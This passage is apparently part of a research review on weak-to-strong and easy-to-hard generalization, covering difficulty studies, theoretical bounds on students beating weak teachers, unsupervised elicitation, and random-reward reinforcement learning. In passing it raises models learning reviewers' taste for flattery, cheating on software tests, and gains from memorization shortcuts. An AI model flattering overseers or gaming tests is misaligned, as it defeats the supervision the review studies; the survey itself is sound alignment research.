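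Gains shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test groups grew. On MMLU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighboring groups but much worse on those from about the middle of the range upward. Across the datasets, training on questions much easier or much harder than the test questions sometimes left a model less accurate than no training. Larger models scored higher but showed the same pattern.

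Most human measures of difficulty correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. A third-grade question about pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving ranked in the hardest tenth for models, and a college question about classifying an enzyme ranked in the easiest tenth. The strongest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics, and 0.49, for the number of steps in arithmetic word problems. In competition mathematics, the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08.

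Some of the losses may have causes other than difficulty. On the competition mathematics, finetuning on the dataset's solutions lowered every model's accuracy, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions that the models had written. The drop suggests that finetuning can damage a model that already follows instructions well, whatever the difficulty of the examples. But general damage would not explain why the gains cluster around the training difficulty. Kordi and colleagues also trained on one narrow difficulty group at a time, whereas a real supervisor could use everything from the easiest problems up to the hardest ones people can check.

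### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Developers train recent reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether this kind of training carries over to harder problems.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated math problems from templates, so they could make a problem harder without changing the method needed to solve it. For example, a model might train on counting the rectangles inside an octagon and then be tested on a twelve-sided figure. Reinforcement learning on simple versions improved performance on problems of medium complexity, but brought little further gain on the most complex ones.

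Two studies had more favorable results on tasks where harder problems mainly need more steps. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on 802 simpler planning problems improved performance on harder ones with every method except plain finetuning, and reinforcement learning worked best. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that a small model trained on Rubik's Cubes a few turns from solved could also solve cubes one or two turns further from solved.

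Other results were negative. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes five models, each trained on one of five difficulty levels. The models trained on the two hardest levels also solved simple problems, but those trained on easier levels did not generalize to harder ones. *POPE* (2026) added easy problems to reinforcement learning on hard ones to test whether the model would build on what it learned from the easy problems. A hard problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The easy problems sped up early progress, but the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than one trained on hard problems alone.

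Part of this conflict may come from how reinforcement learning works. If a model never solves a problem, no attempt earns a reward, so there is nothing to reinforce. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) supports this explanation with a mathematical analysis and experiments. Models trained without simple examples failed to learn the complex task. With simple examples included, they solved problems more complex than any they had trained on. Models trained only on very simple problems also failed.

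This could explain why Llemma, which solved about one hard problem in seven, gained nothing from reinforcement learning on hard answers, while other models learned most from the hardest levels. The kind of easy problem matters too. The successful experiments used simpler versions of the same task, whereas the easy problems in *POPE* were arbitrary. When *POPE* paired a single hard problem with a related easy one, the interference was smaller, but the model still learned more slowly than it did from the hard problem alone.

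### Why the studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated generalization because it used human measures of difficulty. If many questions that people find hard are easy for models, a model can do well on a "hard" test without generalizing far. But Hase and colleagues found that models were less accurate on harder questions by almost every human measure they tried. Both findings can be true if the questions people find hard are harder for models on average, but many of them are no harder for models than the questions people find easy.

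The baseline also matters. Both studies used ARC, a dataset of school science questions. Hase and colleagues found an SGR near 100% on it, while Kordi and colleagues found almost no generalization. These results are compatible. Llama-2-70b gained a few points from examples, and easy examples gave nearly all of that gain. The newer models gained almost nothing from training at any other difficulty level, so there was little gain for easy data to recover, and their SGR would be close to zero divided by zero.

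When easy training fails to improve a model's score on hard problems, comparing only with zero-shot performance can't show why. The model may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to elicit it. Telling these apart requires a comparison with a model trained on hard data. When Sun and colleagues made that comparison using ordinary finetuning, Llemma solved 12.2% of hard problems after training on GPT-4 solutions to easy problems and 13.0% after training on solutions to hard ones, which suggests the main problem was a lack of ability.

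The studies agree more that easy training often helps with moderately harder problems, and that it helps less as the gap in difficulty widens. On college questions, the SGR fell as the examples went from high-school level down to third grade, although the eighth-grade and third-grade examples also came from a different source. In chess, easy training helped with puzzles rated about 1500 but not 2000. In *OMEGA*, the benefit extended to problems of medium complexity and then leveled off. These results count against the strong form of the hypothesis from Hase and colleagues that the difficulty of the test problem makes no difference to elicitation.

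### Hard for students and impossible to check

Every question in these studies has an answer that a person or program could verify. A college physics question, for example, is hard for most people but routine for a physicist. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that people cannot reliably answer however hard they try, such as unsolved scientific problems.

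Reliable labels run out on problems that people find hard, but whether a model has any ability to elicit on those problems depends on how hard the model finds them. The benign reading depends on there being problems that people cannot check but the model can already solve. Such problems are more plausible because human difficulty and model difficulty are only weakly correlated. The failures that Kordi and colleagues found on questions that models find hard are less relevant to these problems than to problems that are hard for both people and models.

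People may also be unable to check a solution for different reasons. With a million-line program, the obstacle may be mostly length, even if reviewers could understand any single part. The planning and Rubik's Cube tests are closest to this case, since their harder problems needed more steps of a familiar kind. A scientific result may instead depend on a new idea. *OMEGA* tested a mild version of this, using problems where the method learned in training works poorly and the model has to find another. Training brought little or no improvement on these problems, and only limited improvement on problems that required combining two skills the model had learned separately.

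Changing how a problem is presented can be enough to stop generalization. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found that the same Qwen models that carried planning skills over to longer problems gained almost nothing, or got worse, when given the same kind of procedure in a different representation. In all of these experiments, researchers could use an answer key to see where training stopped helping. Supervisors working on problems that nobody can check would not have one, and the model might keep producing plausible answers well past that point.

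## How can a student be more accurate than its teacher?

Most students in the weak-label experiments became more accurate than their weak supervisors, which theorists usually call teachers, even though training rewarded them for matching every label. Since 2024, theorists have proved that this must happen under several conditions, which affects how much a gain in accuracy supports the benign reading. If only a model that already leaned toward what its trainers want could beat its teacher, every gain would be evidence of that lean. But a gain alone is much weaker evidence if a simple model with no knowledge of the world can also beat its teacher.

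### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Suppose a teacher labels programs as safe or unsafe and gets 30% of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, about 70% of the labels in any large group of similar programs are correct, and you can't tell from a program whether its label is wrong. The student gets the lowest loss by giving the correct label a probability of 70% each time. If it then answers with the more probable label, it is right every time. The student needs enough examples for this to work, because the wrong label has the majority about 8% of the time with 11 similar programs, but almost never with 101.

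Now suppose the teacher always misses one kind of security hole, and 30% of the programs have that hole and no other. The teacher is still wrong 30% of the time, but it follows a consistent rule, labeling a program unsafe only if it has some other kind of hole. A student that learns this rule matches every label and is 70% accurate. More labels make the rule easier to learn but don't correct the teacher's error.

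Neither outcome depends on which rule the student is biased toward learning. Averaging out random mistakes recovers whatever rule most of the labels follow, whether that rule is good or bad.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a teacher model's mistakes are poorly described as random noise, because its labels depend only on the input. In principle, a capable enough student could always learn those mistakes, so a theory of how students become more accurate than their teachers has to explain why they often don't learn them.

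### Correcting mistakes through similar cases

Lang and colleagues distinguish two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than its teacher on the kind of cases the teacher labeled. In coverage expansion, the student does well on cases the teacher left unlabeled.

Their example is a crude teacher for movie reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by giving weight to those two words alone. It then repeats all the teacher's mistakes and has to guess on every review the teacher skipped.

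A student built on SentenceBERT does better. SentenceBERT is a pretrained network that turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A simple classifier on top of those numbers can't easily single out one word, so it has to treat reviews with similar meanings alike.

To make this precise, Lang and colleagues give each input x a neighborhood, such as its paraphrases. For a set of inputs U, let N(U) be all the neighbors of its members. Expansion from a group B to a group A means that for every set U within B that makes up more than a fraction q of B,

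P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

For pseudolabel correction, B contains the correctly labeled reviews and A the wrongly labeled ones. If c is 0.8, any set containing half of the correctly labeled reviews has neighbors among more than 40% of the wrongly labeled ones. (The proof needs this only for sets that some possible student would get right.)

The second ingredient is robustness, which means the student gives an input and its neighbors the same answer. A robust student that is right about most correctly labeled reviews must also be right about their neighbors, including many with wrong labels. To copy the teacher's mistakes on those mislabeled neighbors, it would have to get some correctly labeled reviews wrong, which would raise its training loss.

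For a fully robust student that doesn't disagree with the labels too often, the resulting bound is:

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the teacher's error rate. If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, the student disagrees with 20% of the labels, and c is 0.8, the student's error is at most 20% − 4% = 16%. If c is zero instead, the bound is 40%, which does not guarantee an improvement over the teacher.

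Coverage expansion requires the same condition to hold between the unlabeled cases and the labeled ones. Unlabeled cases must have enough neighbors with correct labels. The tighter version of the bound also requires enough neighbors with wrong labels, so that the mix of labels around the unlabeled cases is representative.

Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb movie reviews, using language models to write the paraphrases. The table gives the student's highest error across five training runs. The bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula.

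| Reviews | Estimated c | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error | Student's error where the teacher gave no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but was slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones, a risk that was foreseeable from the lower expansion. Coverage expansion worked for both kinds of review, with errors well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

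Pretraining helped here by producing the representation in which reviews of similar sentiment are close together. That biases the student toward the task, but the bias has nothing to do with honesty or safety. The condition can also fail for the mistakes that worry people most. For example, programs with a security hole that reviewers always miss may resemble each other more than they resemble any correctly labeled program. Most of their neighbors would then have wrong labels too, and a robust student would repeat the mistake on all of them.

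### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a guarantee that doesn't need neighborhoods. They studied models that predict a number, and defined the distance between two functions as their average squared difference:

d(f, g) = average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs x

The student has a fixed representation from pretraining, and finetuning chooses a function on top of it from some set. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. It must also contain the truth. Training picks the function in the set that is closest to the teacher, which is the teacher's projection onto the set. Under these conditions,

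d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher)

Charikar and colleagues call the last term the misfit. It is the student's remaining disagreement with its teacher after training, and the student's error must be lower than the teacher's by at least that much.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student, the teacher and the truth form the corners of a triangle. Because the set is convex, the straight line from the student to the truth stays inside it. The student is the closest point in the set to the teacher, so no other point on that line can be closer. The angle at the student's corner must therefore be at least 90 degrees. This means the squared length of the opposite side, between the teacher and the truth, is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, and rearranging this gives the bound.

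A small example shows how much depends on the set. Suppose a rule scores programs by weighting two unrelated features, safety and tidy formatting. The features are scaled so that the distance between two rules is the squared distance between their pairs of weights. The trainers want only safety to count, so the true weights are (1, 0). Their reviewers, who act as the teacher, are swayed by formatting and use the weights (0.8, 0.5). The teacher's error is (1 − 0.8)² + 0.5² = 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. The table shows three possible students, each trained until it is as close to the teacher as it can get.

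| Features the student can use | Where it ends up | Disagreement with the teacher | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | (0.8, 0) | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Formatting only | (0, 0.5) | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| Both | (0.8, 0.5) | 0 | 0.29 |

The student that can use only safety cannot represent the reviewers' interest in formatting, so that part of their error disappears. Its error is 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04, exactly the limit in the bound. The guarantee doesn't apply to the student that can use only formatting, because its set excludes the truth. Applying the bound to it would give an impossible negative error. This student disagrees with the teacher most and also has the largest error of the three, so disagreement alone doesn't indicate improvement.

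The third student can represent everything the other two can, but it ends up no more accurate than the teacher. The functions it can represent include the teacher itself, so that is the closest match it can find. A student with more abilities than its teacher can still end up as an exact copy.

The gain depends on how well the student's bias, here the set of functions it can learn, fits the target. The student doesn't need to care about safety. If the trainers had wanted only tidy formatting, the student limited to safety would have done badly.

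In practice, the strong model can rarely represent the true function exactly. Charikar and colleagues showed that if the best function available to it has a small error ε, the bound still holds with an extra term proportional to the square root of ε. An ε of 0.01 could therefore add some multiple of 0.1 to the error bound, enough to wipe out a modest gain. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gains were close to the misfit. They also found that strength in this theory doesn't depend only on size, because with few pretraining samples a less expressive model can learn the better representation and act as the strong one.

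*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the loss used in most of the language-model experiments. The convexity assumption is a more serious restriction. Training only the last layer of a network satisfies it, but finetuning all the weights generally does not, so for most of those experiments the bound provides useful intuition but isn't guaranteed to hold.

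### The same labels, a different truth

We can rank the students in the table only because we know the truth. If the trainers also cared about formatting, and the truth were (0.8, 0.6), the reviewers' error would be 0.01 and the error of the student limited to safety would be 0.36. The student would then be much less accurate than the reviewers, even though the reviewers' labels and the student's answers would be the same as before.

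Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this problem is general for the linear students they study. When the student projects its teacher onto the functions it can represent, they replace the inequality with an exact formula:

gain = the part of the teacher's error that the student filters out − the student's own error on correct labels

For the student that could use only formatting, the filtered part is 0.2² = 0.04, and the student's error with correct labels would have been 1. The gain is 0.04 − 1 = −0.96, which matches the rise in error from 0.29 to 1.25.

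Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, the same teachers and the same trained students. In one, a student does 3 units better than its teacher, and in the other it does 1 unit worse. The two situations cannot be distinguished using unlabeled data, however much is available. In another example, teachers with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest part of the teachers' error.

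Some correct labels can resolve the uncertainty. The number needed to choose among several teachers depends on how many unknown directions the resulting students differ in, not on the size of the student's representation. This is encouraging for tasks where people can check a sample of cases. But for value judgments where nobody has reliable labels, or where people disagree about which labels are correct, trainers lack the information they would need to tell whether their student had improved.

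### Gains without pretraining

The third student in the table copied its teacher because it trained until nothing was left to learn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can become more accurate than its teacher by stopping training sooner, even without pretraining.

The teacher and student are both two-layer networks. The bottom layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the top layer. The student has far more random units than the teacher. The teacher learns from correct labels, so its errors come only from its small size. The student starts from zero and learns only from the teacher's labels. Neither network has trained on text or learned any concepts beforehand, yet the student can become more accurate than the teacher.

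The reason is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns some patterns faster than others. In a very wide network, the share of a pattern that the student has picked up from the teacher's labels by time t is

1 − e^(−ψt)

where ψ is the pattern's learning speed. Speeds depend on the network and the data, and in this setting the simplest, broadest patterns are the fastest.

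If the third student learns about safety at speed 1 and about formatting at speed 0.01, then by time 3 it has absorbed 95% of the teacher's weight on safety but only 3% of the weight on formatting. Its weights are about (0.76, 0.01), and its error is 0.06, compared with the teacher's 0.29. By time 300 it has absorbed 95% of the formatting weight too, and its error has risen to 0.27. If the speeds are swapped, its error is 1.18 at time 3 and never falls below the teacher's.

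Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out how the result depends on when the student stops training. For targets at a single level of complexity, a well-chosen stopping time makes the student's error proportional to the square of the teacher's, once the teacher is large enough to learn the target. This rests on an approximation that they support with simulations but have not proved for these networks. When the target mixes simple and complex parts, the parts can require different stopping times, so the improvement may be smaller. Stopping at an unsuitable time gives no improvement, and a student that never stops training reproduces its teacher.

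A student doesn't have to be larger than its teacher to be more accurate. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave teacher and student the same linear model and the same training rule, and trained both to completion. The student beat the teacher when the number of teacher-labeled examples was in an intermediate range. With too few labels it learned too little of the truth, and with too many it also learned the teacher's noise. Under some conditions, the student beat the teacher in two separate ranges, with a gap between them where it did worse.

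*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes a similar mechanism. The student trains for fewer steps than its teacher, and is the weaker model in that sense, but the shorter training filters out some of the teacher's noise. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) adds that if most of the teacher's error is variance, the part that would change if the teacher had trained on a different sample, a student's error can always shrink faster with scale than its teacher's.

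These proofs concern simple models, so they don't show that the same mechanisms produced the gains in GPT-4. They do show that we can't infer from a gain alone that a model tends toward what humans intend, because a network of random units can be more accurate than its teacher without any concept of human intentions.

### How large the gain can be

A student may still need pretraining to improve greatly on a poor teacher. Medvedev and colleagues prove that in their random networks, the student's error is at least about three quarters of the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could therefore have a student with an error as low as 0.0075, but if the teacher's error is 0.9, the student's can't be lower than about 0.61. The limit doesn't apply if the student starts from a pretrained solution, because pretraining can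 replace its general bias toward simple patterns with one suited to the task.

*Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* reaches a more optimistic result for a simplified classification problem. The teacher's labels are barely better than random guessing, and the student either succeeds or ends up guessing too, depending on the conditions. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that the student in this model has strictly better features than the teacher from the start. The two analyses are therefore compatible, because a student can do very well with a very poor teacher, but only if it has some advantage that suits the task.

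Another limit comes from the training objective itself. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured both error and disagreement by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They proved that

teacher's error − student's error ≤ C · √(disagreement between them)

where C is a positive constant. A student can't be much better than its teacher while giving nearly the same answers. But naive finetuning consists of reducing that disagreement, so the better the training succeeds at its stated objective, the less room it leaves for a gain. Yao and colleagues conclude that the teacher should be as accurate as possible and that the student should not train on its labels for too long.

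They found a similar limit on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. On yes-or-no questions, a disagreement of 0.01 keeps the student's average calibration error within about 10 percentage points of the teacher's, and a disagreement of 0.0001 keeps it within 1 point. A student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher therefore becomes overconfident too.

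The random-noise example shows that better accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration either. That student was always right but only 70% confident in its answers. People who use a model in cases they can't check would have to rely partly on its confidence, and accuracy gains from weak labels are little evidence that its confidence is well calibrated.

Adding more teacher-labeled examples can also remove the student's advantage. Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory predicts this for simple models, and they point to a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which it eventually happened, even though the student was much more capable than the teacher. This is a difficulty for any plan that relies on weak labels being cheap and plentiful.

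### What the proofs leave open about values

In the geometric results, the student's gain over its teacher comes from the part of the teacher's error that the student fails to learn. The theorems apply equally whether it fails because the intended concept is easier for it to learn (the benign reading) or because it lacks the capacity, time or data to copy the teacher (the failed-copying reading). They therefore can't be used to choose between the two readings.

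Theory suggests that a student should beat its teacher when the student's bias, meaning the functions it can reach and the order in which it learns them, suits the target better than it suits the teacher's errors. Pretraining seems to supply such a bias for the sentiment of movie reviews. Whether it does so for honesty or safety is an empirical question, and there are plausible arguments both ways. People have written far more about honesty than about the blind spots of any particular group of reviewers, which could make honesty the faster pattern to learn. But a liking for flattery, confidence and tidy presentation is also common in human writing, so a pretrained model might learn a reviewer's weakness for these just as fast.

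The example with two learning speeds suggests tracking the student's error during training. If the student learns the intended value faster than the reviewers' bias, its error should fall below the teacher's early on and then climb back toward it. If it learns the bias faster, its error should approach the teacher's from above and never fall below it. Measuring these errors requires correct labels for the value in question.

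## Did the model already know the task before training?

A language model gets most of its biases from pretraining, which could have helped the strong students in different ways. The pretraining data may have included the task and its answers, or the student may have learned the underlying concept so well that it needs few labels, or none, to apply it. To see how much the weak labels add, researchers have tested models before training on them. They have also replaced the supervisor with something worse, such as the model's own guesses or a coin flip.

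### What a prompt alone brings out

If a model does as well with a prompt as with finetuning, finetuning taught it little about the task. Burns and colleagues checked this on seven of their language tasks by comparing finetuning on correct labels with zero-shot prompts and with five-shot prompts, which place five solved examples before the question. Both kinds of prompt did poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, five-shot prompts did about as well as finetuning on many of the tasks.

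They then used the weak supervisor's answers in the five examples. Accuracy was lower than with correct answers, so the labels still mattered. But for the largest students, prompting with five weakly labeled examples worked at least as well as naive finetuning on weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting. So on these tasks, a short prompt could produce much of the largest students' improvement over their supervisors.

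In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles after training than they had zero-shot. The models had learned some chess in pretraining, and imitating a poor player made them less able to use that skill. So bad enough labels can keep a model from using an ability it had before training.

### Measuring salience

EleutherAI compares salience to the prior odds in Bayes' rule. The student's prior favors the intended concept, but the weak labels are evidence for the supervisor's labeling pattern. Suppose the starting odds are 1,000 to 1 for the intended concept, and each label that fits only the supervisor's pattern halves them. Ten such labels would bring the odds to about even. Finetuning doesn't literally follow Bayes' rule, but the comparison explains why what a student learns depends on the number and kind of wrong labels as well as on salience.

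One way to measure salience is with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a frozen model's internal activations as input. If the model represents a concept in an easily accessible form, the probe should find it. Burns and colleagues trained probes on correct labels for a subset of the language tasks. The probes averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on correct labels.

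Finetuning the model on weak labels before fitting the probe on correct ones raised the probe's average accuracy to 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the naively finetuned student's own answers. This training method doesn't work without correct labels, but the result suggests that a student can represent the right answer and still give the wrong one.

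Burns and colleagues also tried to raise salience directly. They removed the human preferences from their reward-modeling data and trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations and responses. The text included responses that people had ranked worst, so it shouldn't have revealed which ones people liked. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points, on a task where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so the increase isn't just a general improvement in the strong model.

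This is some of the best evidence that salience helps cause the gains, because the researchers changed salience and the gains grew. However, people or stronger models had written some of the responses, which may have given the student examples of good answers.

### Pretraining leakage and the image test

The same weakness affects the original experiments on a much larger scale. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained, in some form, simple science questions like the ones in their tests. Pretraining data would not contain such examples of superhuman abilities, so those abilities might be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, which would make the five-shot results especially optimistic.

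"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes an image experiment designed to avoid leakage. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The student was pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images alone, so it had never seen a category label. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was 42%.

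A student can therefore beat its supervisor without having seen the task's answers in pretraining. That counts against the strict version of the familiarity reading, under which the gain should mostly disappear without those answers. But DINO represents pictures of similar objects close together, so removing the answers from pretraining probably left the categories salient to the student, even though it had no names for them. The test is also a favorable case, since Jeon and colleagues later found that a similar pair of models recovered almost nothing on unfamiliar kinds of images.

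A language version of the experiment would need a task that people have hardly written about, directly or indirectly, but whose correct answers the experimenters know.

### Training without a supervisor

If the concept is salient enough, the supervisor may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, finetuned pretrained models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together, using the score

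U = α · (sum of log P(each label | its question and all the other labeled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which should happen when all the labels follow one concept that the model knows. The weight α sets how much this part counts. The second part penalizes logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a math problem as correct. Without this penalty, labeling everything "true" could score well.

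The paper includes four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logical consistency requires only that each statement and its reverse get opposite labels. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless meets this requirement, but so does labeling lying and cheating as more harmless. The first set of labels scores higher because it matches the model's concept of harmlessness, which makes each label easier to predict from the others.

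The search begins with about eight random labels. It repeatedly selects an example, assigns the label to which the model gives the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, which helps it recover from poor early choices. It keeps these harmful changes less often as the search goes on. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

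The table shows the percentage of test questions that Llama 3 models answered correctly with each source of labels. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, labeled each example ten times, and Wen and colleagues used the majority answer.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school math problems (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
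| Judging answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The labels that the models produced worked about as well as correct labels on three tasks and better than human labels on the fourth. Robustness to errors can't fully explain this, because when Wen and colleagues added random mistakes to correct labels until they were only as accurate as the models' labels, the results were substantially worse.

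The human training labels for Alpaca came from one annotator per example, while the test answers were the majority vote of four people. ICM therefore predicted a human consensus better than training on individual opinions did. That is useful, but it doesn't go beyond human judgment. The model did exceed people at predicting the gender of blog authors, which human annotators got right only 60% of the time. But it may have learned this in pretraining, because the web contains plenty of writing by people whose gender is stated or obvious from their names.

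Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They described the goal as choosing the more "helpful, harmless, and honest" response, used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, and trained a reward model on them. On average, another Anthropic reward model scored the assistant as highly as one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. This is the most favorable result here for the benign reading, because a short description of what the trainers wanted replaced the human labels, and the target was close to what developers want from a real assistant. But the reward model that scored the assistants was built for training such assistants, so any blind spots it shared with them would not lower their scores.

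ICM did no better than guessing on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to defeat it. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and made pairs in which only one poem did. The instructions asked only which poem was better, so nothing connected quality to the sun. A supervisor with unusual preferences has to communicate them, which labels can do, because a model can't infer them from a salient general idea of quality.

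### How little elicitation these tasks need

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of ICM produced its gains. They first prompted models with randomly labeled examples, which recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labeled examples. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example came within a point of correctly labeled ones. The examples apparently helped by showing the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it.

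Random labels didn't always work as well as correct ones. On the school math problems, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and 68% with correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues closed 83% to 100% of the gap by using the model's predictions as examples for another round of predictions, and by removing contradictions between rounds. They concluded that matching correct labels on such datasets "is not a very high bar".

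They also found problems with the original results:

- They could not reproduce ICM's performance with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%.
- On TruthfulQA, the rule for removing contradictions used the correct answers to decide which responses had to share a label. One obviously false response could therefore reveal the labels of the others.
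- On the blog posts, they measured zero-shot accuracy at about 75%, 10 points higher than Wen and colleagues had. That leaves ICM only a few points to add.

The near-tie with correct labels also depended on the size of the training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels added around 10 more points on GSM8K and Alpaca. The unsupervised methods they tested gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to near chance. They did not test ICM at this size. They think this is because larger finetuning runs probably teach the model something new. So the premise that finetuning only selects among things a model already knows may hold for small runs but fail for larger ones, even on school math.

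### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score even when the rewards are random or based on wrong answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct final answers, the usual method, raised its score by 29.1 points. Assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4 points. In the paper's first version, rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1 points.

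Their explanation starts with the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples several attempts at a problem, then makes the above-average ones more probable and the below-average ones less probable. For stability, it also clips the updates, ignoring any change in probability beyond a limit, commonly 20% in either direction.

Suppose the model writes a certain word 90% of the time, and clipping sets limits of 72% and 108% on that probability. The probability can fall to 72% but can never reach 108%, so clipping restrains some decreases and no increases. Under random rewards, increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out on average, so clipping makes the model more likely to do what it already did most often.

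Before training on spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math wrote its reasoning as computer code, without running it, 65% of the time. Afterward it did so more than 90% of the time. This model's answers are more often correct when it reasons this way, so strengthening the habit raises its score. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo2, which had no similarly useful habit to strengthen.

Other researchers suspect that the model had memorized the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct 3.8%. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the improvement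 to memorization shortcuts that training activates.

Memorization may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards using training data that does not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This makes it less likely that the model had already seen the training problems, although it could still have memorized the test. Another explanation in the review is that strong models from any family can gain from random rewards, and that clipping has too small an effect to explain those gains. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

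Some of the gain may appear only because the starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers with official or standardized results for the same models, and found discrepancies. If a poor prompt lowers the starting score, training can appear to improve a model's reasoning when it has only taught the model to cope with the prompt.

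A later experiment separates the reward from the rest of the training setup. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, sometimes preceded by an instruction to solve a math problem and sometimes alone. The results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction was present, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suggest that the instruction elicits useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

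Random labels wouldn't have the same effect in the weak-to-strong experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so even random rewards can strengthen something it already does. In naive finetuning, the student learns its answers from the labels, so random labels would push its accuracy toward chance. But the Qwen results show that a large gain after training can be very weak evidence that the supervision was good.

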